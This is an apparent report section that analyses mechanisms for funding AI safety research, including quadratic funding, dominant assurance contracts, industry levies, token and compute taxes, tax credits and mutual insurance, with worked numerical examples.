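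Field trials have mostly used free tokens instead of money. In 2019 Democrats in the Colorado House of Representatives used 100 tokens each to rank spending bills, and Taiwan's government has used the method in its Presidential Hackathon, a competition for public-service projects. These trials show that people can follow the rules, but not that the results were efficient, because nobody knew how much each option was worth to the voters.

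Tokens became popular partly because of the objection that buying votes with money favors the wealthy. Someone with ten times another person's wealth might be willing to pay ten times as much for the same result, and so buy ten times as many votes. Those votes would cost 100 times as much, because the cost rises with the square of the number of votes. This limits the richer voter's advantage but doesn't remove it. The objection applies equally to the pivotal tax and the Samuelson condition, which also measure benefits in money. Giving every voter the same number of tokens removes the advantage, but voters can then show only how much they care about one option compared with others on the same ballot. A token vote could therefore help divide a safety budget between research and audits, but it would not show how large the budget should be.

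### Letting the industry vote

Romer (1993), in *Implementing a National Technology Strategy with Self-Organizing Industry Investment Boards*, proposed letting the firms in an industry vote to tax themselves to pay for shared research. They would first petition the US secretary of commerce, who would hold a hearing on whether the plan met a genuine public need. The firms would then vote on a tax of, say, 1 per cent of sales. If enough of them approved, counted by sales, by number of firms or both, every firm in the industry would be legally required to pay. The firms could later vote to repeal the tax.

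Each firm, rather than the government, would choose which of several competing non-profit boards received its payment, and any firm could start a new board. At a tax rate of 1 per cent, an AI developer with $10 billion of American sales would owe $100 million. It might send half to a board for alignment research and half to one for shared tests. Romer would cap the tax at around 2 per cent, charge it on imports but not on exports, and ban the boards from lobbying. The boards would have to make their activities public and could not pay for work that a firm would do in-house, which would make it harder for companies to pass off product development as safety research.

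American farmers have a similar arrangement under a 1937 law. They can adopt a binding "marketing order" if two-thirds of growers, or the growers of two-thirds of output, vote for it. They usually vote again every six years. When Romer wrote, about three-quarters of these orders raised money for research, development and promotion. Firms sometimes fund shared research voluntarily. CableLabs, a research organisation, collected 2 cents per subscriber per month from cable operators that served 85 per cent of American subscribers.

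In these precedents, industries paid for work that helped them. AI developers might likewise fund work on reliability or research that protects their shared reputation. But they would have little reason to vote for protection that mainly benefits hospitals or people who never use AI. If the industry receives a quarter of the total benefit and bears the whole cost, and valuations are like those in the five-group example, even a perfect industry vote would produce only a quarter of the efficient budget.

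Romer thought the biggest risk was that existing firms would use the tax to protect themselves from new competitors. His safeguard was to let firms withdraw their money from a board they distrusted. This works well for research but badly for audits, since a developer could move its money from a strict board to a lenient one. A vote weighted by sales would also let the few largest AI developers decide, while one vote per firm would let many small developers impose costs mainly on their larger rivals.

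### Experts and citizens

Experts know more about the work but have a stake in the budget, because many of them would receive the money. The field is also small, and in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) warn of a "monoculture" among AI evaluators, who often share social networks and ideas about risk with developers' staff. If such a group voted on how much society should spend, the result might reflect its shared outlook as much as the evidence.

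Romer's account of American science funding suggests limiting experts to choosing projects through peer review, while legislators set the total budget. Peer review also stops legislators from directing money to their own districts. When this restraint weakened, the research money Congress assigned to particular projects without peer review rose from $9 million in 1982 to $707 million in 1992. If voters or their representatives set the AI safety budget and experts chose the projects, each group would make the decision it is best able to judge.

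Citizens bear most of the risk, but few have studied it. The median voter may still come close to the right budget if people overestimate the value of the research as often as they underestimate it, but voting does not correct a mistake that most people share. For example, if all five groups believe the research is worth half its true value, the winning budget falls from $150 million to $75 million. More public information would help, but somebody has to produce it, and voters have little reason to read it if they know their one vote will hardly matter.

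### What the polls measure

American polls show broad support for safety rules. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which nine in ten Americans supported guardrails on AI. In the same polling, 86 per cent favoured compulsory independent safety standards for developers, even if they slowed AI development. They also cite a 2025 survey by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO is a body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems independently of their developers. In Fathom's survey, 56 per cent trusted independent experts to develop guardrails, 67 per cent had a positive impression of IVOs and 70 per cent considered them an important first step. The last two figures call for some caution because Fathom promotes IVOs.

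None of these figures shows how much people would pay. The Quinnipiac question about slower development mentions a trade-off, but not a financial one, and people who care little about new AI products give up almost nothing by accepting it. Some respondents may also assume that developers would pay for the standards. The same poll result would fit a budget of about $290 million if 86 per cent of 340 million Americans would each pay $1 a year, or about $29 billion if they would each pay $100.

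A useful poll would describe a specific reduction in risk, state the yearly cost to the respondent's household and ask whether they would vote for it. Pollsters could quote different costs to randomly chosen groups to find the amount at which support falls below half. This would estimate the largest budget a majority would accept. The efficient budget may differ because it depends on the average valuation rather than the median.

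### People without a vote

A national vote leaves out people abroad who benefit from the research, so it can produce a smaller budget than the efficient one, which takes everyone's benefits into account. If D and E lived abroad, a pivotal tax on A, B and C alone would lead to a budget of $160 million, even if all three were honest and the research protected all five groups equally. Voters may care about foreigners to some extent, which would narrow the gap, but the voting rule doesn't require them to.

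Future people cannot vote or pay, but including them can change whether safety spending is worthwhile. On Jones's baseline assumptions, with the costs counted in full, it is worthwhile only if a future generation is included. A legislature could appoint a trustee to vote for future people. But under a pivotal tax or quadratic voting, the trustee would be spending someone else's money and so would not personally lose by exaggerating how much safety is worth to future people. The legislature, which present voters would choose, would have to decide in advance how much weight to give future lives.

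## Matching funds and conditional pledges

With matching funds, anyone can propose a safety project, supporters show how much they value it by donating, and a government or foundation adds to their donations. Nobody has to draw up a list of proposals first, as they would for a vote on a safety budget.

Most matching schemes use a fixed rate, which raises the total but doesn't stop free riding. If a government matched gifts one to one in the five-group example, A would still give $70 million and the other groups would give nothing. The budget would reach $140 million instead of the efficient $200 million. A higher rate could close the gap, but the government would need to know the groups' valuations to set it correctly.

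### The quadratic rule

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a rule that needs no such knowledge. Their method, now usually called quadratic funding, borrows its logic from quadratic voting. A project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where c₁ to cₙ are the contributions from its n supporters. The match is the difference between F and what the supporters gave. A single donor who gives $100 gets no match, because squaring the square root of 100 gives 100 again. If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000.

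In the five-group example, the groups settle on these gifts:

| Group | Gift ($ million) | Square root | Research added by one more dollar of gift | Worth of each dollar of research to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.5 | 4.95 | $2.86 | 35 cents |
| B | 18 | 4.24 | $3.33 | 30 cents |
| C | 4.5 | 2.12 | $6.67 | 15 cents |
| D | 2 | 1.41 | $10.00 | 10 cents |
| E | 2 | 1.41 | $10.00 | 10 cents |
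| All five | 51 | 14.14 | | $1.00 |

The square of 14.14 is 200, so the match is $149 million and the budget is efficient. Multiplying the last two columns for any group gives one dollar, so no group gains by giving more or less. The result is general because each donor stops giving when their marginal benefit equals their share of the sum of square roots. Those shares add up to one, so the marginal benefits do too, which is the Samuelson condition.

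### Who pays for the match

The $149 million match still has to be funded. Buterin and colleagues first assume that a tax pays for the match and that contributors ignore their own share of the tax. This assumption matters more as the number of donors grows. If each group were a thousand identical people, a member of A would give only $24.50, and all the gifts together would come to $51,000. Taxes would pay for almost the whole $200 million, so the gifts would work much like votes.

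If the five groups split the tax equally and take it into account when they give, D and E stop giving and the budget falls to about $114 million. With a thousand people in each group, the budget settles near $100 million, half the efficient level. Buterin and colleagues similarly find that, in general, funding can stop when another dollar would still yield about two dollars of benefit. They think the problem is smaller for projects that benefit only a small part of the population.

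The tax can also leave some groups worse off. Even if everyone ignores the tax when deciding how much to give, D pays $31.8 million in gifts and equal taxes, but its benefit is only about $21 million higher than when it was free riding on A.

A foundation could fund the match instead, so contributors wouldn't have to consider a tax, but no foundation can promise an unlimited match. Sponsors usually solve this by scaling down every project's match by the same proportion. Buterin and colleagues calculate that if a sponsor pays a tenth of the full match to a project with many small donors, funding stops where another dollar would still produce roughly ten dollars of benefit. When thousands of people benefit, that may still be much better than unmatched gifts.

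### Fake accounts and friendly donors

Under this rule, a donor can raise the total by posing as several people. If C splits its $4.5 million equally between two accounts, the total rises from $200 million to about $225.6 million. C gives no more than before, so whoever pays for the match has to cover the extra $25.6 million. With ten accounts, the total would be about $351 million.

Honest donors can cause a similar problem if they care about one another. Suppose D and E each value the other's benefit as highly as their own. Each then gives as if its a were 40 instead of 20, and the budget rises to $240 million, although the research does no more good than before. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (Miller, Weyl and Kanich, 2025) proves that such sympathy leads to overfunding in general. When the match is limited, the project whose donors include the most friends gets a larger share of it,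 which leaves less for the others.

Much of the practical evidence comes from Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software, mostly connected with the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. By late 2024 its grants programme had distributed more than $64 million to over 3,500 projects, according to Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* (2024). Pasquini (2020), in *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements*, studied two rounds from 2020 that lasted 19 and 16 days. In the main categories, the matching funds required by the formula exceeded the available money in less than four days. He also found that at least 20 per cent of project teams' gifts to other projects were reciprocated. Some of those teams may have liked each other's work, but collusion would produce the same pattern.

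Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteer managers of Gitcoin rounds, and six said that the formula favoured the most popular projects too heavily. The researchers had already designed an alternative, known at Gitcoin as cluster matching. It sorts donors into groups and increases a project's match only when people from different groups support it. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated people who had given to the same project as a group. Of the 38 rounds held from late 2023, 32 used the new rule, alone or blended with the old one. All eight managers thought it divided the money better, though half worried that it would discourage people from taking part.

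Giveth, another donation platform, ran a trial of cluster matching. Its *GIV-Earth Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024) reports that 58 of 75 projects received more than they would have under the plain formula, and 15 received less. This shows that the rule spreads money more widely, but not that the projects that gained were better.

Two rounds in October 2025 combined cluster matching with an identity score for donors, a minimum gift of $1 and a cap on each project's match, according to Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025). In the larger round, ten projects reached the $10,000 cap, so the cap, not the matching formula, determined the awards for half of the $200,000 pool. The project Recon ranked fifth by donations but 28th by match. Only nine of its gifts, worth about $150, qualified, and four of those came from people who had supported no other project. The controls may have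 stopped fraud, but they would treat a sincere newcomer who cares about only one project the same way as a fraudster.

According to Gitcoin, another round used encrypted voting, which deters collusion in the same way as a secret ballot.

Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* counts 1,286 donors in the October 2025 rounds, down from 28,190 a year earlier. Donations fell from about $295,000 to $37,000. The later rounds covered 64 projects instead of 496 and offered a much smaller match, so the controls are not the only possible cause. But a public fund for AI safety that relied on small donors could not assume that they would keep giving.

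### Letting developers direct public money

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes quadratic funding with AI developers as the donors. Under his plan, the government would insure developers against catastrophes too large for private insurers, and any developer that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join. Developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on its estimated risk. No government could pay compensation after human extinction, so for that risk the fee would work as a tax on risky training runs.

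A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. Respondents would earn more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In theory, anyone who expects most of the others to answer honestly would then earn the most by doing the same. Developers also have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answers when calculating its fee.

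The government would use part of the revenue to match developers' gifts to safety research. Developers and research institutions would propose projects, developers would give to the ones they liked, and the government would add the quadratic match. Trout thinks the projects would need little vetting, because developers would choose research likely to reduce their fees.

Charging developers fees equal to the full expected harm to the public would answer the objection that they would ignore benefits to everyone else in an industry vote, because research that reduced the expected harm would reduce their fees by the same amount. But if the survey used to set the fees understates the risk, the research budget will be too small. The match would also have to come from money that developers could not otherwise get back. If unspent revenue lowered their fees, they would count the match as partly their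 own money and give less.

Matching would also make researchers less independent, because they would need developers' gifts to attract public money. A project likely to expose a weakness in a leading developer's models might therefore struggle to get either kind of funding.

### Could a few developers collude?

Trout accepts that his scheme needs defences against collusion and fraud, but says little about how they would work. Developers could collude without using fake accounts or funding anything but real research. Suppose four developers value research equally, each with an a of 50. If they act separately, each gives $12.5 million, and a match of $150 million brings the budget to the efficient $200 million. If they agree to give $50 million each, the match rises to $600 million and the budget to $800 million. Each developer is then about $32 million better off, while the government pays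 an extra $450 million for research whose last dollar is worth 25 cents.

Each developer would be tempted to cheat, a weakness of cartels that Buterin and colleagues emphasise. In the example, a developer could gain about $26 million in one year by cutting its gift to less than $5 million. But if the others then ended the arrangement, the cheat would lose $32 million in the next year alone. Pasquini shows that collusion can last when the same participants expect to meet round after round, as a few large AI developers would.

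The four developers could abuse the rule more directly by proposing projects that are really product development and agreeing to fund one another's. If each proposes one project and all four give $1 million to every project, each developer spends $4 million and its own project receives $16 million.

Cluster matching would be a poor remedy here because it would treat four developers that support the same projects as a single group, whether they are colluding or have each recognised good work. A limit on the total match would cap the losses from collusion, but setting it would require knowing roughly how much research is worth funding, which the formula was supposed to reveal. For so few donors, a fixed budget and independent reviewers seem safer. Quadratic funding looks more useful for dividing a modest sum among projects with many unconnected supporters.

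### Pledges that bind only if others sign

Some safety goods are useful only once they are complete. Suppose a shared test suite costs $10 million, is open to everyone and is worth $3 million to each of four developers. Together they would gain a net $2 million from it, but none would pay for it alone.

An assurance contract, which Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt proposed in 1983, makes each pledge conditional on the others. Each developer promises to pay $2.5 million if all four sign and owes nothing otherwise, so none risks paying for half a test suite. But a developer that expects another to refuse gains nothing by signing, so the deal can fail simply because everyone expects it to.

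In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok added a payment to signers if the deal fails, which makes it a *dominant* assurance contract. Here, the organizer charges each developer $2.6 million if all sign and pays each signer $0.1 million if any developer refuses. A developer's net gain is then:

| What the other three do | If it signs ($ million) | If it refuses ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| All sign | 3 − 2.6 = 0.4 | 0 |
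| At least one refuses | 0.1 | 0 |

Signing is better in both rows, so a developer doesn't need to guess what the others will do. Because all four sign, the organizer never makes the failure payments. It collects $10.4 million, spends $10 million on the suite and keeps $0.4 million.

The organizer has to be willing to abandon the suite if anyone refuses. A developer that expects a charitable foundation to cover a missing share can refuse and still get $3 million of benefit without paying. The unanimity rule also gives every developer a veto over the tests. A developer that expects an embarrassing score could demand easier questions before it signs.

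Buterin and colleagues' more basic objection is that Tabarrok's result depends on the good's value jumping at a single level of funding. If the value rises smoothly instead, they argue, the contract can still leave the good badly underfunded. A test suite may be close to all or nothing, but half the money for alignment research usually still pays for some useful work, and a threat to cancel everything over one missing pledge would be hard to believe.

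### When the organizer misjudges the valuations

The contract works because the organizer knows that each developer values the suite at more than $2.6 million. Suppose one of them values it at only $2.5 million. The four valuations still add up to $11.5 million, more than the suite costs, but that developer would lose $0.1 million if everyone signed, so it refuses if it expects the others to sign. The suite then goes unfunded, and the organizer owes the three signers $0.3 million.

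Charging the reluctant developer $2.2 million would let the deal go ahead, but it would also give every developer a reason to claim reluctance, which is the preference revelation problem again. A developer with no use for the suite might also sign just to collect the $0.1 million failure payment, if it is confident that someone else will refuse.

An organizer can still expect a profit if it is slightly unsure how much each developer values the suite. If each developer independently has a 90 per cent chance of valuing it at $3 million and otherwise has no use for it, all four sign about 66 per cent of the time and the organizer can expect a profit of about $165,000. If the chance is 70 per cent, all four sign only 24 per cent of the time and the organizer can expect to lose about $88,000. Such contracts therefore seem best suited to a few developers whose needs are well known, and least suited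 to new kinds of safety work whose value is hard to judge.

### How AI safety donors coordinate

Donors who already want to give can still waste money by funding the same group twice or by each waiting for another to go first. In 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked academics for better ways to coordinate foundations. Brandl and colleagues describe one that doesn't require a common bank account. In each round, every donor divides its money among projects in proportion to the benefit it got from each project's funding in the previous round, and the divisions gradually approach the one the Nash product rule would choose.

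AI safety funders have mostly coordinated in simpler ways. The AI Safety Fund, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023, has pooled more than $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes one group of grants, chosen by competitive review from over 100 proposals, that included work on evaluating dangerous capabilities. Pooling keeps each contributor from simply picking its favourite project, although contributors may still influence the fund's priorities.

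Other donors share information and decide separately. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* describes a platform where funders who contact the organisers can read private comments from reviewers and other funders. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, publishes the grants and reasoning of individuals who direct money on its behalf. Four of them together gave $135,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs an online forum for alignment research. Another gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an AI safety group in Sydney, and wrote that colleagues had heavily influenced his assessment. Sharing views saves donors from repeating the same checks, but it can also spread one person's mistake to the others.

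Quadratic matching has funded AI safety work only on a very small scale. In a 2024 round for many kinds of charitable projects, one that tested messages about AI risk received $96 in matching funds, according to Manifund's *EA Community Choice*. A match this small is weak evidence of how the method would work with millions of dollars.

### Paying after the results

A funder can also wait to see which work proves useful and then pay for it, which is called retroactive funding. A prize is a version in which the funder announces the target in advance. The funder doesn't have to predict which projects will succeed, but researchers need money to live on in the meantime.

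Investors could pay a project's upfront costs in return for the right to collect any prize it earns. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a one-in-four chance of earning a $500,000 prize. The expected payout is $125,000, so an investor might accept the deal. On average, the funder pays more per attempt than it would with an ordinary grant, but it pays only for successes, and the investor has a reason to screen out weak projects. Trials in charitable circles close to AI safety have been small. One programme planned three payouts of $10,000 for community projects, and another let applicants look for investors if it had not funded them directly.

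In April 2025 Gitcoin ran retroactive and quadratic funding side by side to support software projects at different stages of maturity (Gitcoin, 2026). Funders can check records of who uses a piece of software. They can similarly check whether other laboratories have adopted a test suite or an interpretability method, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a precaution prevented. Retroactive payment therefore favours safety work with visible results, and possibly work that developers find convenient to adopt.

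Awarding prizes after the work is done also rewards gambling, because a project that might produce either a valuable safety method or a dangerous new capability can win a prize for the method but faces no penalty for the capability. Investors therefore have little reason to care about the danger. Once researchers have published their findings, the funder can use them without paying. A promise of future money is more credible if the funder deposits the money with a third party at the start, though it then sits idle until the judges decide.

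## Levies and taxes on AI developers

Matching funds and prizes depend on voluntary donations. A government can instead require AI developers to pay. A levy is a compulsory industry charge that funds a stated purpose, such as safety research, whereas ordinary tax revenue goes into the general budget.

### One charge, three purposes

A charge on AI could raise money for research, bill developers for the benefit they get from that research, or discourage AI use that harms other people. These aims call for very different rates. Suppose customers buy $100 billion of AI services a year, and each percentage point of tax cuts their purchases by $1 billion. Suppose also that the efficient research budget is $200 million, as in the five-group example, and that the industry gets a quarter of the benefit.

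| Aim | Tax rate | Fall in use | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge the industry for its own benefit | 0.05% | 0.05% | $50 million |
| Pay for all the research | 0.2% | 0.2% | $200 million |
| Cover harm of $20 per $100 of use | 20% | 20% | $16 billion |
| Raise as much money as possible | 50% | 50% | $25 billion |
| Cover harm of $80 per $100 of use | 80% | 80% | $16 billion |

The 80 per cent tax prevents four times as much use as the 20 per cent tax but raises the same amount. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, find this conflict between reducing use and raising money in most of the leading proposals. A tax that sharply reduces AI use shrinks its own base, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down. A government that came to rely on the money might also be reluctant to see the harmful activity decline.

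At a rate of 0.2 per cent, the conflict hardly matters. Customers give up purchases worth only about $200,000 more to them than they cost to supply, which is a thousandth of the money raised. This loss grows with the square of the rate, so at 20 per cent it is $2 billion. That is acceptable only because the tax also prevents $4 billion of harm.

Critics often object that AI taxes would raise too little. *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (Michel, 2026) cites an optimistic forecast of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year and points out that even a 100 per cent tax on it would not cover the American budget deficit. Safety research needs far less money. Jones's method implies $34 billion a year at an elasticity of 0.01, which is about 2.4 per cent of that spending, and $3.4 billion at an elasticity of 0.001, or about 0.24 per cent.

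### What to tax

The table compares five things a government could tax. An open-weight developer publishes its model's trained parameters so that anyone can run the model.

| Base | What the government measures | Main ways to avoid the charge | Small and open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations used to train a model | Train abroad, or train more efficiently | A size threshold can exempt small developers; open-weight developers pay even if they earn nothing |
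| Tokens sold | Units of text a model processes for customers | Under-report tokens, or run models in-house | Open-weight developers pay only on services they sell |
| AI revenue | Sales of AI products | Attribute the sales to other products in a bundle | Loss-making start-ups still pay; free models escape |
| Profit | Revenue minus allowable costs | Move intellectual property to a low-tax country | Loss-making firms pay nothing |
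| Capital spending | Data centres, chips or their electricity use | Build abroad | Firms that rent computing power pay through higher prices |

The developer that pays a levy may not be the one that ultimately bears its cost. Economists call the question of who does the incidence of a tax. A developer can pass the levy on to customers through higher prices if they have no good substitute, but its shareholders bear more of the cost if customers can easily switch to a free open-weight model.

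Michel, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks a charge on computing power is especially damaging because businesses use AI to make other things. The charge raises costs at each stage of production, so consumers pay a hidden tax that varies with the number of stages. It also discourages firms from using computing power where that would be the most efficient way to do the work. He expects lower investment and eventually lower wages. These objections matter much more at a rate of 20 per cent than at a fraction of 1 per cent.

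A profit tax avoids some of these problems. Gordon and Patel note that taxing a true windfall doesn't discourage the investment behind it, but warn that windfalls are hard to capture and that substantial revenue may be years away. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, but they received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Ramzanali also criticises bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Michel responds to such criticism that immediate deductions only postpone tax, and that companies deduct wages immediately too. But postponed payments are of little use to a safety fund if the danger is only a few years away.

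Data centres are hard to hide, but many American states subsidise them instead of taxing them. Ohio expected its sales tax exemption for data-centre equipment to cost $136 million in 2026. According to TechRadar's *'They seem to have more money than God'*, it cost $1.6 billion, about 150 times CAISI's yearly budget. Ending such exemptions would raise money without a new tax. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes Tax Foundation analysts who fear that ending a federal tax break would drive data centres overseas. But Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres, predicts that companies would build them in America without the subsidies.

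Britain's Economic Crime Levy protects small firms by charging fixed amounts according to revenue. Under changes described by the Gambling Commission, a firm with UK revenue just under £500 million would pay £36,000, while one just over that threshold would pay £500,000. The largest firms would pay £1 million, whether their revenue was £1 billion or £10 billion. These bands are simple to administer, but they give growing firms a reason to stay just below a threshold and charge the largest firms a lower percentage of their revenue. A flat percentage of revenue above an exempt amount would avoid both problems.

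### A tax on tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. Under a 10 per cent tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents. The customer's country would receive the money wherever the model ran, and companies with revenue below a threshold would pay nothing. The tax is meant to protect public finances and living standards if AI displaces workers, but a safety levy could use the same tax base.

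A company could cheat by reporting fewer tokens than its model processed. There is often more than one valid way to divide a text into tokens, and a model may also generate hidden reasoning that neither the customer nor the auditor sees. Irwin and colleagues would therefore make the cloud company that runs the model check the figures in up to three stages:

1. It compares the developer's report with its own records, without looking inside the model.
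2. If that fails, it charges a "norm" rate based on average token use for that type of model and language.
3. As a last resort, the developer has to show third-party auditors how the model generated its output.

Irwin and colleagues concede that only the third stage would work today, because the first two depend on unsolved technical problems. The third stage is also the most intrusive, since it exposes the developer's trade secrets. A company that both owns the cloud and sells the model, such as Google, would be checking its own reports.

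If the tax is a percentage of the bill, officials may not need to count tokens, because they can check invoices, as they do for other sales taxes. Counting tokens matters mainly when the customer gets no separate bill for AI use, as with a free chatbot or a software subscription that includes AI.

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines receives no bill for using it, and no outside cloud provider can check its use. Irwin and colleagues suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. This would be a lot of surveillance to enforce a small levy, although a government might want it for other safety reasons.

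They would also exempt AI that businesses buy to produce other goods and services, which answers Michel's objection about hidden costs. But a company that replaces its call-centre staff with purchased AI would then pay nothing, even though the tax is meant to address this kind of automation.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing compute, partly because a more efficient model may need half the computing operations to produce the same 1,000 tokens. A compute tax would then raise half as much, while they expect a token tax to raise the same amount. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but revenue from their 10 per cent surcharge would also halve if competition led developers to pass the savings on to customers.

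### American proposals in 2026

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. Large AI companies would pay the higher of 2 per cent of the value of their tokens and 3 per cent of their AI revenue (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). These rates would rise with unemployment once it exceeded 5 per cent. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said that taxing the higher amount stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. At the starting rates, a company would pay the token tax only if its tokens were worth more than one and a half times its AI revenue, which might happen if it gave away much of its service.

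The bill treats open-weight models differently. The company that runs the model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). This would spare open-weight developers but require officials to decide why a company adopted AI.

Leddy describes two other proposals from the same month. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax data-centre operators' gross receipts and end bonus depreciation for data centres. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, about five times what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. In March, Senator Brian Schatz was drafting a tax on AI companies' revenue, according to an Axios report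 cited in Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also proposed a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

The sponsors mostly want to spend the money on jobs, displaced workers, housing, public lands and infrastructure. None of them lists AI safety research, although Casar's jobs programme would cover scientific research in general. Their bills show that politicians will consider charges large enough to fund safety work, but that this work would compete with more popular uses of the money.

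### When dearer compute makes AI safer

A tax on computing power might also reduce risk directly by slowing developers down. But safety research uses computing power too, so the tax could make matters worse. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model this trade-off as a race in which each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's performance p and safety s are

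p = B × P^β

s = A × S^α / p^θ

where P and S are the amounts of compute it spends on performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that spending is, while α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The number θ (theta) measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. Safety is expressed as odds, so an s of 9 means a 90 per cent chance that the developer does not cause a disaster.

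A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, the winner gets the prize only if no developer causes a disaster. If all developers are alike, more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, so a tax improves safety only if θ is greater than 1. Suppose also that the tax leads a developer with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster to halve its spending on both performance and safety. If θ is 1.5, that chance rises to about 91.5 per cent, because the less capable system is much easier to make safe. If θ is 0.5, it falls to about 88.3 per cent, because the cut in safety work does more harm than the slower progress does good.

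Jensen and colleagues checked this condition by computer for many sets of values but did not prove it. They also note that there is much less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does. A government therefore can't yet tell whether a compute tax would make AI safer. Taxing only the compute used for performance would avoid the harm to safety research, but it would give developers a reason to label performance work as safety work.

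The model is also relevant to exemptions. When safety gets much harder as performance improves, cheaper compute for the weaker of two rivals does less for safety than the same discount for the stronger one, because closer competition tempts both to neglect safety. Exempting the leader's nearest competitor could therefore make AI development less safe. Exempting a start-up far behind the frontier would probably do little harm, because it barely competes with the leaders. A very large discount for a single developer makes disaster unlikely in the model, because its rivals can't keep up and it can concentrate on safety. In practice, a government would have to create a near-monopoly and trust it to be careful.

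### Tax credits and relabelled research

A government can also reward safety work by letting companies subtract part of the cost from their taxes. An article by Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel, summarised in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel*, proposes tax credits for basic and applied safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products. Companies that broke the rules would pay escalating penalties, which would fund public research on AI safety.

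The penalties would be an unreliable source of funding because they would raise the least when every company complied. The credits could cost a lot without producing new research. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on safety research and $400 million on making its products more reliable. A 20 per cent credit for safety research would cost the government $20 million even if the developer changed nothing. If the developer relabelled half of its reliability work as safety research, the cost would rise to $60 million.

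Paying only for spending above last year's level would remove the first $20 million but not the $40 million for relabelled work, because relabelling would look like an increase in spending. Requiring companies to publish the results would do more to discourage relabelling. The AI Futures Project proposes the same requirement for its minimum share of computing power.

A credit also gives no immediate benefit to companies that owe no tax, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, unless the government pays them the unused amount in cash. Profitable rivals such as Alphabet could use the credit at once. A direct grant would avoid this problem and let reviewers judge a project before the government paid for it, though it would take longer to arrange.

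### Compulsory insurance

Trout's 2025 proposal would have developers pay for shared research through an insurer they jointly own. The few frontier developers would have to buy about $2 billion or more of cover against specified catastrophes, including failures of critical infrastructure and harm from biological or nuclear weapons. They could not use a "captive", an insurer owned by the one company it covers, because it would have little reason to challenge its owner.

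Insurers told Trout they might offer a few hundred million dollars of such cover for about 6 to 10 per cent of the policy limit a year. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. But Trout expects insurers to refuse policies much above $500 million, so he wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The law would require developers to buy the cover but not to join the mutual. If they failed to form one, the government could force insurers to set up a joint pool, which would charge developers more.

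A mutual insurer covering all the frontier developers would have good reason to fund shared research. Suppose a $30 million project would reduce expected claims by $10 million at each of five developers. None would pay for it alone, but the mutual would save $50 million in expected claims and could return the surplus to its members. Separate insurers would have less reason to pay, because a rival could use the findings and then offer the same customers a lower price.

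This solves the free-rider problem among developers but not between developers and the public. The mutual doesn't pay for losses above the policy limit, so it would undervalue research on the worst disasters. Trout also warns that if courts hold developers liable only when they fall below normal industry standards, a single insurer may avoid research that would raise those standards. He therefore favours making developers liable for the harm they cause even if they were not careless.

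A flat levy gives developers less reason to be careful than insurance priced by risk does. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, for example, gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil, so careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout considers such funds reasonable only alongside strict regulation. This objection is weaker for a levy meant only to pay for research, but such a levy should not replace safety rules.

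### Reserving the money for safety

A government can reserve levy revenue for safety research, which is called earmarking, or let legislators decide each year how to spend it. Earmarking gives researchers more predictable funding and makes the money harder for a hostile administration to redirect. But the amount then depends on the industry's sales rather than on how much research is worth paying for. If the industry grows quickly, the levy could raise more than researchers can use well, and a slump could cut the budget while the work is still needed.

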